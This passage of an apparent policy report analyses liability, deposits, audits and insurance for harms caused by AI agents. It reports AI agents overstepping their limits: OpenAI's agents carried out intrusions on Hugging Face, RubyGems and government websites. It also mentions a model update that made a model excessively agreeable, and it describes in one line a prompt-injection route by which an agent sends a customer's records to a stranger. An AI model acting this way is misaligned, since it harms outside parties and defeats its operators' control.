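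|---|---|---|
| B only | 100% | Yes, for $1,000 |
| A and B | 50% | No |
| A, B and C | 33% | No |

The same is true of every other firm that skipped its check, so the customer wins if only one firm was careless but loses if all three were. If A and C check, B would have to pay for any loss caused by skipping its own check, so it checks too. But if A or C skips, B can skip without risking having to pay. The firms could therefore end up either all checking or all skipping.

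Courts can adjust the test to avoid such results. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. He could not show whose pellet it was, so the court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his.

Under this rule, each of the three firms would be liable if it skipped a check, so each would have a reason to run one. But the customer would still have to prove which firms skipped their checks. An expert who can reconstruct the agents' work may charge far more than $1,000, so the customer may never sue. Some members of IMDA's group considered this a familiar problem that courts could handle, while others thought that AI agents make proof exceptionally hard, because even a full review of a model and its training data may not reveal what went wrong.

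### Liability without fault

Strict liability would spare the customer some of the work of proving fault. IMDA describes one version in which a designated party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The firms would have to argue among themselves about the cause, at their own expense.

Singapore's courts apply a strict liability rule from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The rule covers landowners who bring something dangerous onto their land that then escapes. Some members of IMDA's group saw a useful analogy with an agent that escapes its instructions, but others were reluctant to class AI agents as dangerous things. A purchasing agent would fit that class poorly, since it can order office chairs for years without harming anyone.

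The paper, from May 2026, recommends no particular policy. Most of the group thought existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They objected that strict liability could be too open-ended and create *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays. If A had to cover every failed order, the customer might spend less time describing what she wanted.

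### Product liability

Product liability, the best-known form of strict liability, makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Dickinson Wright reports that US courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed.

Under the *component-parts doctrine* in US law, a company that makes a sound component is usually not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. The company can be liable if the component is defective or if the company played a substantial part in designing the finished product.

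Suppose A's agent writes "12" on an order and means 12 boxes, while B's agent reads it as 12 single items. Each agent works as its maker described, but the combination fails. The doctrine would tend to protect B as a component maker and place liability on whoever assembled the product. But no person assembled it, because A's agent picked B's agent from those available at that moment. Srinivasan says a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer counts as the assembler even though it never specified the parts.

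There is a good argument that it is, because the developer wrote the procedure for finding partners and could have required a common format for quantities or a list of approved agents. However, the comparison with a factory is imperfect, since no factory would let a machine choose unfamiliar parts from unknown suppliers for each item. The developer might also have been unable to test the combination, because B's agent may not have existed when the orchestrator went on sale.

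Whatever a court decided about the assembler, the customer might still get nothing under product liability, because US courts generally leave purely financial losses, such as money wasted on unsuitable goods, to contract law. Product liability would be more useful to her if the agents had ordered a faulty heater that burned down her house.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive has a similar limit. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses or the loss of data used for professional purposes. If a defective agent erased a business's booking records, the business would have no claim under the directive, though a person who lost family photographs might. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and IMDA notes that it covers defective AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December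 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law.

If several companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. National law then governs how they divide the cost. The victim doesn't have to work out each company's share, but she still has to prove that a product was defective and caused her loss. In some difficult cases, courts can presume the defect, the causal link or both.

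The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European customer with a purely financial loss, as in the case of the three firms, therefore still depends on contracts and national rules about fault.

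### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own words would also fail under this rule.

The law bars only the defence that an AI system acted independently. A company can still dispute whether its system caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to others. When the customer sues A, B and C, each firm can still blame the other two.

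AB 316 therefore prevents one kind of responsibility gap but does little about diffuse responsibility. Srinivasan points out that the law does not settle how to divide blame among several companies whose agents combined without a person's direct approval. It also does not require the companies to keep records of what their agents passed to one another.

### Dividing the loss among the firms

Suppose a court, or a new law, makes all three firms liable. What they do next depends on how the law divides the $1,000.

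Under *several liability*, each firm owes only its own share. If the shares are equal, no firm checks, because a third of the loss is too little to justify spending $4 on a check. The customer gets her money back if every firm can pay, but the loss is no less likely than before.

Under *joint and several liability*, the customer can collect the whole $1,000 from any one firm, which can then ask the others for their shares. If A pays and recovers $333.33 each from B and C, it loses the same amount as under several liability, so again nobody checks. This rule makes it easier for the customer to collect, but it does not make the firms more careful as long as they can all pay.

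The result changes when some firms have no money. If C cannot pay, A and B bear $500 each and both run their checks. Either would also gain $1, less the cost of verification, by paying for C's check, but each would rather the other paid.

If neither B nor C can pay, A bears the whole loss, and it will pay for all three checks if it can verify the other firms' work cheaply enough. Joint liability then makes A the monitor Alchian and Demsetz describe, even though A never agreed to that role. If A cannot see the other firms' checks, it runs only its own and bears an expected loss of $20 that it can address only by choosing other partners or charging more.

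*Fault-based shares* divide the loss among the firms that failed to take care. If skipped checks can always be proved, all three firms check, as they would with a reliable trace. If only some can be proved, a firm whose partners check will itself check only if the chance of proof is above 40%.

| How the law divides the loss | Circumstances | Checks run | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, one third each | All can pay | None | $30 |
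| Joint liability, equal contributions | All can pay | None | $30 |
| Joint liability | C cannot pay | Two | $18 |
| Joint liability | B and C cannot pay; A cannot see their checks | One | $24 |
| Joint liability | B and C cannot pay; A can verify and buy checks | Three | $12, plus the cost of verifying |
| Fault-based shares | The customer can prove who skipped | Three | $12 |
| Fault-based shares | She cannot prove it | None | $30 |

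Fault-based shares are the best of these rules when fault is cheap to prove, but otherwise they are no better than the worst. Combining them with joint liability would help the customer, because she could collect the full amount from one careless firm and leave it to recover the other firms' shares. She would still have to prove that at least one firm was careless.

### A presumption against the orchestrator

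Srinivasan suggests another way around the problem of proof. Courts could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible and let the developer rebut that presumption, so the customer would at least know whom to sue.

Suppose A built and runs the agent that chose B and C. If A can never escape liability, it has the same incentives as if it alone bore the loss. A's software decides which agents to hire, so A can refuse any agent that doesn't supply evidence of a check.

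The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on what A has to prove to rebut it. If A only has to show that it ran its own check, it has no reason to pay for anyone else's. The customer must then pursue B and C, and if she cannot prove that they skipped their checks, they have no reason to run them. The total expected cost is then $24.

A stricter rule would presume A liable unless it showed that another firm's failure caused the loss. A would then want signed records of every handoff, which the customer could never have obtained. If those records reliably exposed a missing check, all three firms would check. But A would sometimes pay for losses it did not cause, because B hid what had happened.

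The presumption is less attractive if A rents its orchestrator from a software company that supplies it to thousands of businesses. That company may know nothing about A's orders. It could reduce some risks by limiting which agents its software hires, but it could not tell whether a customer needed left-handed or right-handed door hinges. It would probably require A by contract to reimburse it for any claims, as AI providers already do for some claims.

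A court could instead place the presumption on whoever deploys the orchestrator. That would suit errors that depend on the purchase, while the developer would remain liable for faults in how the software selects partners. Neither version works if the agents deal with one another as equals, without an orchestrator.

Srinivasan also lists joint liability and liability in proportion to fault as options for legislators. Reliable records of handoffs matter more than the choice among these rules, because both proportional liability and the stricter presumption depend on those records.

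### Bills in Congress

As of early November 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically on liability for AI agents. The best-known proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October. It concerns hacking and would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to people and companies that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

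The bill is meant to fill a gap in the existing act, which requires intentional access without authorisation. A company may not know that its agent is breaking into anything. The bill's test for developers would be based on what they knew about the agent's abilities and what they did to restrain it.

Its test for operators is harder to interpret, because recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind. Hawley is clearer in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he says he wants to make users liable for deploying agents recklessly and corporations liable for designing them recklessly. If the final wording required the software itself to be reckless, defendants could readily dispute whether software can be.

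The bill would not help the three firms' customer, because nobody hacked her. She could not use the existing federal act either, because it allows private claims only for losses of at least $5,000. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a different bill with a similar name. Warner introduced it on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and nondiscriminatory transfer, not to liability.

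*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes a broader proposal, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March. Developers would face claims for several kinds of harm, including financial harm, so the bill would cover ordinary business losses. A developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable. Courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited liability, so they might not enforce the 12-month caps.

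The draft would do more to compensate the customer than to prevent harm. As the three-firm example shows, joint liability among companies that can all pay does not by itself make any of them more careful. A deployer that substantially modified an AI system would count as a developer, but Stone's summary does not cover how the draft would treat a combination of unmodified agents that selected one another.

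### Claims after the 2026 intrusions

Much of this difficulty does not arise with the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI both built and ran them. The victims know which company to approach, and most of the remaining dispute concerns intent, care and the kinds of harm the law recognises.

There were other targets besides Hugging Face. According to Dickinson Wright, the software registry RubyGems had to pause new sign-ups in May after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times. OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties".

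So far, the victims appear to have borne the immediate burden. Hugging Face's staff had to fight off the attack, and RubyGems lost part of its service while sign-ups were closed. OpenAI has borne a burden of its own, since it investigated the attack, slowed its development work and held back a model, but this did not compensate anyone outside the company.

The cap in a provider's terms would not normally stop these victims from claiming, because it binds only the provider's customers. Someone without a contract can therefore be better placed to sue than a paying customer, but still needs a legal claim. Keith's report on the Congressional Internet Caucus panel suggests that a negligence case might examine whether OpenAI isolated its training environment well enough, watched its agents closely enough and acted quickly enough once it discovered what they were doing. Keith quotes Aaron Rieke,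 a former Federal Trade Commission official, telling companies that lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". The panel also warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent had broken the law.

Dickinson Wright describes a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has brought against OpenAI under California's laws on computer fraud and unfair competition. The nonprofit argues that the company cannot avoid the consequences by claiming that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the case and points to its published technical report, its slower development and its decision to withhold a model that did not meet its safety standards.

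These facts may show that OpenAI responded responsibly once it understood the problem, but they are weaker evidence that it took enough care beforehand.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. His case covers much more than the intrusions, including the protection of children.

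As of November 2026, no court appears to have decided who must pay for the intrusions. Neither Hugging Face nor RubyGems is a plaintiff in either case, so a plaintiff's victory would not automatically reimburse them. They would have to bring their own claims or settle with OpenAI.

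## Deposits and insurance

A judgment against Firm B is worth only as much as B can pay. OpenAI could probably pay for the damage its agents did in July, but many businesses that run agents are small, and an owner can empty a company's bank account before a claim arrives. A party is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Deposits and insurance set money aside before anything goes wrong.

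### Firms with little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed with a model of accidents that a party takes too little care when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they would not have to pay the remaining $70,000.

If B owns only $300, it skips its $4 check even when it is liable for the whole $1,000, because it can't lose more than it owns. The check therefore saves it an average of $3, and B would need at least $400 at risk to justify spending the $4.

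B will also take on work that is not worth doing. If A and C run their checks, a job that pays B $3.50 leaves it an average profit of 50 cents after its expected loss of $3. If B had to pay for failures in full, it would turn the job down, because the cheapest way of doing it safely costs $4.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose A and C skip their checks, and a court would hold B fully liable if B skipped its own. B then checks, because skipping would expose it to a 3% chance of losing $300, or $9 on average, and checking removes that risk. But if A and C check, B's check removes only a 1% risk, and B skips it as before.

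### A deposit and a random audit

The customer could require each firm to leave $400 with a neutral party before the order starts, and to forfeit it if the order fails. Every firm that takes part then has enough at stake, and no owner can move the money away. However, the three deposits exceed the loss by $200, so somebody outside the team must keep the surplus. Like a budget breaker, that party may profit from failure.

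Deposits can be much smaller if a firm forfeits its money for skipping a check, whether or not the order fails. Suppose auditors examine 5% of orders at random and always notice a missing check. An $80 deposit is then enough, because a firm that skips a check loses an average of $4 (5% of $80). If the firm forfeited the deposit only when a skipped check caused a failure, which happens 1% of the time, the deposit would have to be $400 to have the same effect.

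In general, the smallest deposit that works is:

deposit = cost of the check / (chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds a missing check)

More audits allow smaller deposits but cost more. If an audit of one order costs $50 and covers all three firms, the options are:

| Orders audited | Deposit per firm | Audit cost per order | Total expected cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 | $0.50 | $12.50 |
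| 2% | $200 | $1.00 | $13.00 |
| 5% | $80 | $2.50 | $14.50 |
| 10% | $40 | $5.00 | $17.00 |

The total includes $12 for the three checks but not the cost of tying up money in deposits. At an interest rate of 10% a year, leaving $80 on deposit for a week costs a firm about 15 cents.

A deposit large enough for one order is too small for many. If B's $80 covered 100 orders, B could skip every check, save $400 and lose at most $80. A deposit of $400, rather than $8,000, is enough if the auditors examine five orders in each batch of 100 and report at the end of the batch, because a firm that skips every check is certain to lose it. B would also lose money on average by skipping only a few checks, since each one saves $4 but raises the chance of losing $400 by up to five percentage points.

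### Audits that make mistakes

If auditors find only 80% of missing checks, the deposit for a single order has to rise from $80 to $100. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that earlier economists treated a wrongdoer who cannot pay and one who is never caught as the same problem. Here they need different remedies. Money posted in advance solves the inability to pay, but undetected breaches require better audits or an even larger deposit, which the firm may not be able to afford.

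Auditors may also punish the innocent. Suppose they find 80% of missing checks but also wrongly report a missing check in 10% of the audits of careful firms. Checking now reduces the chance of a forfeit, given an audit, by only 70 percentage points. The deposit must be about $114:

$4 / (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ $114

A careful firm then loses about 57 cents per order to false accusations, on top of the $4 it pays for its check. It will either want higher fees or leave the market. If auditors accuse careful firms as often as careless ones, no deposit, however large, gives firms a reason to be careful.

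The auditor may also be corrupt. An auditor earns at most $50 for the job, but B would pay up to $80 to stop the auditor from reporting that B's check is missing. The possible bribe is larger when audits are rare. If 1% of orders are audited, the deposit is $400, so B could offer eight times the auditor's fee. This makes the cheapest arrangement in the table the most vulnerable to bribery.

The auditor could post a deposit too. If a second auditor re-examines one audit in ten and always detects a false report, the first auditor needs $800 at stake to turn down an $80 bribe. This works only if the second auditor is honest. Letting auditors keep the forfeited deposits would make bribes less attractive, but it would also reward auditors for false accusations.

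### Deposits that keep small firms out

A firm that handles 100 orders at a time needs a deposit of $4 per order, while a firm with a single order needs $80. Deposits therefore favour large firms, even over small firms that are just as careful.

Shavell makes a similar objection to minimum asset requirements. In one of his examples, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay the expected loss and might have run the plant reasonably safely.

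Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm a person could cause. If the state requires $1,000 in assets from anyone who could cause a $1,000 loss, lowering the minimum to $990 admits people who own almost as much as they could be ordered to pay. Hardly any of them will take on work that does more harm than good, and those with worthwhile work can now do it, so the lower minimum is better.

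In that model, the state cannot see how careful anyone is, so a minimum keeps the poorest parties out but does not make the others more careful. An audited deposit can do both, which is a strong reason to prefer it where audits are reliable. B, with its $300, could also work in smaller batches of 60 orders with three audits each, for which it would need to post $240.

### The insurer as a paid monitor

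An insurer can back a small firm with its own money. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes combining insurance with deposits for AI agents, because many agent protocols treat identities as easy to obtain even though agents remain unreliable.

But insurance can remove the reason to be careful. Suppose A and C run their checks, and B buys a policy that pays the full $1,000 if an order fails. B no longer loses anything from a failure, so it skips its check. The insurer expects to pay out $10 per order and charges at least that much.

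The insurer can do better by lowering the premium when it has evidence that B ran its check. If verifying the check costs the insurer $2 an order, it can offer B a $10 premium without the check or a $2 premium with it. B will spend $4 on the check to save $8 on the premium. The total cost of B's part falls from $10 to $6, and the insurer does the job of Alchian and Demsetz's monitor without owning any of the firms.

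An insurer is also harder to bribe than an auditor. If it ignored a missing check, it would take on an expected loss of $10, while B would save only $4 by skipping the check, so B could not profitably offer a large enough bribe. B could still bribe an individual inspector who works for the insurer, but the insurer has a financial reason to catch him.

Insurers have worked to reduce risks in other fields. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical fires. Insurers of anaesthetists later pooled data on malpractice claims, used it to develop safer practices, and cut premiums by 15–25% for those who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances may explain part of the decline.

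Trout and some co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents, so they have an interest in presenting insurance favourably. But they also report that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging findings. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so it can save money by preventing accidents or by making fault harder to prove. If the three firms' customer can never prove who skipped a check, B's liability insurer has little reason to find out.

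Competition can also weaken monitoring. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers competing for customers failed to insist early on basic protections such as a second login step. They suggest that requiring these protections earlier could have reduced the surge in ransomware that sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021.

### Making everyone insure

The firms that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. Without insurance, B skips its check and expects to lose $3 per order. With the well-designed policy, it would pay $6 per order, $4 for the check and $2 for cover. Shavell makes the same point about the party with $30,000. If it bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear.

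In his model, a party that cares only about its average outcome never buys insurance against a harm larger than its assets. A party that dislikes risk buys it, but only if it has enough assets. Someone else therefore has to require insurance. A could refuse to pass work to uninsured agents, or the law could make insurance compulsory, as it does for drivers. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some of the harms.

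Compulsory insurance makes firms bear more of the cost of what they do. Shavell describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing a harm of $1 million. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance this person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of insurance, the premium alone is $5,000, which may discourage a pointless risk. The requirement may also stop someone who cannot raise $5,000 from doing something worthwhile.

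In Shavell's model, compulsory full cover leads firms to take the right level of care if insurers can observe that care, and no care at all if they cannot. A firm with $500 would run its check without insurance, because 1% of $500 is $5, which is more than the check costs. It would stop running the check if the law forced it to buy full cover from an insurer that never looked at its records.

Even partial cover can weaken a firm's incentive to run the check, because paying the premium leaves the firm with less money at stake. A firm with $450 has just enough to make the check worthwhile. After paying $60 in premiums, it has only $390 to lose, so the check saves it at most $3.90, which is less than the check costs.

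A law that requires insurance for agents should therefore also guarantee insurers access to the evidence, such as signed records of each check. Without that access, it would be better to require an audited deposit.

### What insurers sold in 2026

For years, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and it was unclear whether they covered it. Insurers call this *silent cover*. As of March 2026, silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers had not priced this risk and often did not know how much of it they had. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

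Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general policies. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that insurers can add to commercial general liability policies. Businesses buy these policies to cover claims by outsiders. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms so far.

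The standard form defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or code. That definition would include an agent built on a language model. If B's agent ordered a faulty heater that burned down the customer's house, a policy with this exclusion might not pay.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In January, Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, announced cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for autonomous agents. By July, the highest limit on the market was $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. Some insurers instead add AI to an existing cyber policy, often with a lower limit. Trout and colleagues consider these products expensive and often narrow, with limits 10 to 100 times too low for the largest companies.

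AIUC comes closest to the paid monitor. Fortune (2025) describes its plan to combine a standard for agents, independent audits that try to make an agent fail or leak data, and insurance with a price that depends on how safe the agent is. The standard, AIUC-1, is unusual among AI standards in setting minimum test results:

| Standard | Issued by | Testing | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Required, with no minimum result | Every few years |
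| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Recommended | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Required, with no minimum result | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Required every quarter, with minimum results | Every quarter |

Trout and colleagues, who make this comparison, acknowledge the conflict of interest. A company that writes the standard, sells the insurance and earns more when more agents qualify could be tempted to make the tests easy. Unlike an ordinary certifier, though, it would have to pay for some of the failures, as long as it keeps enough of the risk itself.

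Insurers can also ask about an agent's permissions. One rule of thumb is that no agent should be able to do all three: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send information out or make important changes. An agent that can do all three could follow instructions hidden in a web page and send a customer's records to a stranger.

### Too little history

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but there are few for AI agents. Claims data takes a year or more to become useful. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy.

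An insurer learns slowly from claims, even if nothing changes. If A and C check every order and B never does, there is still a 5% chance that 300 orders in a row go well. By the time the insurer had seen that many, B might have switched to another model.

An insurer that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones also risks losing the careful ones, which economists call *adverse selection*. Suppose half of its customers always check and cost it nothing, while the other half never check and cost it $10 per order. It has to charge $5 per order to break even. The careful firms can save money by cancelling, and if they do, only careless firms remain and the price rises to $10.

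Tests can partly replace history as a basis for setting prices. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices on how an agent performs in realistic trials and on how much a customer uses it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing to price each episode separately according to the customer, the task and the record of the agent's steps. For B, that could mean one price for an order with a recorded check and another for an order without one.

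Early insurers of nuclear power also had almost no accidents to learn from. They estimated one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was roughly right. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the insurers' engineers could inspect reactors that would change little for decades.

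AIUC estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though it warns that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst incidents, however, seem to be getting more expensive. In a typical case from 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false claims by its AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

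### Many failures at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 orders, each with a 1% chance of losing $1,000. It expects to pay $100,000 in total. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $130,000, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

Now suppose all 10,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every order fail. The expected loss is still $100,000, but the insurer will pay either nothing or $10 million, so it must have access to the full $10 million. Selling more policies to users of the same model increases the amount it might have to pay at once.

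Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through a direct software connection. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within about a week. A faulty update like this could affect thousands of insurance policies at once, and so could a court ruling that expands liability, a flaw in a common protocol, or a chain reaction among agents from different companies.

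The danger is reduced because model companies offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a second supplier ready in case the first goes down. A second supplier helps with an outage, which is obvious at once, but helps less with a subtle error that nobody notices for a week.

Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures that originate in the underlying model. If B's agent picks a bad supplier, B will say that it configured the agent badly, which its policy covers, and the insurer will blame the model. Settling this dispute takes detailed logs, and even the best tracing methods often misidentify the step that caused the failure. The exclusion also leaves B without cover for model failures, which it can do least to prevent.

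### Losses beyond private insurers

A large enough disaster would exceed what private insurers can pay. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. For comparison, they put US losses from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 at tens of billions of dollars, and those from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion. After those attacks, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and the US government had to step in.

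The usual model for a solution is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for American nuclear power. It divides the cost of an accident into three layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Private insurers | About $500 million |
| Middle | The nuclear industry collectively | About $13 billion |
| Highest | The government | The rest |

The middle layer makes each company pay for the others' accidents. As with the three firms, a shared loss alone gives each member only a weak reason to be careful, but the industry also monitors its members. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects plants and shares incident data, and their jointly owned insurer gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents have declined sharply since then. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar jointly owned insurer for the leading AI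 developers.

The comparison with nuclear insurance has several weaknesses. A new generation of AI agents takes about eight months to develop and deploy, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants, so an inspection goes out of date much sooner. A reactor stays in one place and has a known operator, whereas anyone can copy an open model. Nuclear insurers know fairly well what a careful operator does, while AI researchers are still working out how to judge a model's safety. A reactor accident usually involves a single plant, but a flaw common to several models could cause losses for every member of the AI pool at once.

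One advantage of a smaller pool is that its members have more reason to watch each other. If three or four companies shared the middle layer, each would bear a large part of any loss.

Public backstops bring back the problem that Shavell described, on a much larger scale. One of his examples was an electricity company with $200 million that has to insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. If its training and inspections do not affect its premium, it may spend less on them than it would without insurance. Similarly, if AI developers together owed at most $13.5 billion for a catastrophe costing $500 billion, they would be liable for less than 3% of the harm, compared with 30% for B with its $300.

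Abolishing the cap would change little, because hardly any company could pay $500 billion. Shavell's other suggestions are more promising for harms of this size. The state can regulate safety directly or threaten the people in charge with prison, and neither approach depends on how much the company owns.

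## Distributed developers and ownerless systems

The threat of prison works only if somebody is in charge, and nobody is in charge of some AI systems. Thousands of people may have modified the same model, strangers may have trained it on their own computers, or an agent may keep running after its owner has lost interest or died. Without a central company to act as Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, other people must do the monitoring or it won't get done.

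### Models that anyone can modify

A company that rents out access to a model can look for suspicious requests, close accounts and replace the model for every customer at once. It gives up most of this control when it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can still count downloads and test the modified versions that other people publish, but it cannot monitor or recall private copies. If it finds a fault, it can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safety limits.

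Even a well-known fault may go unrepaired. Suppose Firm B and 99 other firms use the same free model, and each handles 100 orders a year. A flaw in the model adds one percentage point to the chance of losing $1,000 on an order, so it costs each firm $1,000 a year and all of them $100,000. A repair would cost $20,000. No firm would pay that alone, and each would rather have the other 99 pay. If one firm handled 5,000 orders a year, the repair would save it $50,000 a year, so it would pay. Large users therefore have a reason to maintain free software that small users also benefit from.

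European Union law imposes fewer duties on open-source developers than on other software suppliers. The AI Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the last two duties apply if the provider uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and architecture. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of those models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, although they may never hear about an incident involving a copy that someone else runs privately.

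Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the EU AI Act. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and few people who adapt a model use nearly that much.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for defects in the software and the volunteer who wrote it is not. A company that substantially modifies a product before selling it also counts as a manufacturer. A company that sold an agent built on a volunteer's model could therefore be liable if the agent damaged a customer's property. This is sensible, because the company can test the model and charge for the risk. But a consumer who downloads the model directly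 from the volunteer has no manufacturer to claim from.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, creates a role between volunteer and manufacturer called the *open-source software steward*. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. From December 2027, when the Act applies in full, stewards will need a security policy and will have to cooperate with regulators and report certain security problems. Regulators cannot fine stewards, so they face little penalty for monitoring poorly. A steward's duties would cover a flaw that let an intruder take over B's agent, but not the agent's poor choice of supplier.

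### Training a model with strangers

An open model usually starts with one developer, but strangers can also train a model together. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, using 330 contributed computers. Most had consumer graphics cards and home-style internet connections, and they joined and left throughout. The run was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre.

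Agora splits the model into seven stages, and each contributed computer, or *worker*, holds one stage. A coordinating program sends text through one worker per stage, measures the error in the model's predictions, and sends corrections back along the same route. Workers in the same stage regularly average their weights. One worker's bad results can therefore affect every other worker's.

Pluralis kept the jobs that required the most trust. Its gatekeeper program verified newcomers' software, and only its own computers calculated the averages. A newcomer with outdated weights had to take part for 500 steps before its weights counted. Each worker also ran a program that shut it down after certain faults, such as failing in two of its last three averaging rounds. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized". Strangers supplied much of the computing power, but Pluralis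 could refuse to admit them.

Those controls mainly deal with faulty or outdated computers. A worker that deliberately fakes its results is harder to catch. One solution is to have a second worker repeat every calculation, but that uses half of the available computing power. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, also from Pluralis, tested a cheaper method on separate, smaller models. A trusted verifier between two stages keeps a running average of what the workers send:

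new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average of the latest results

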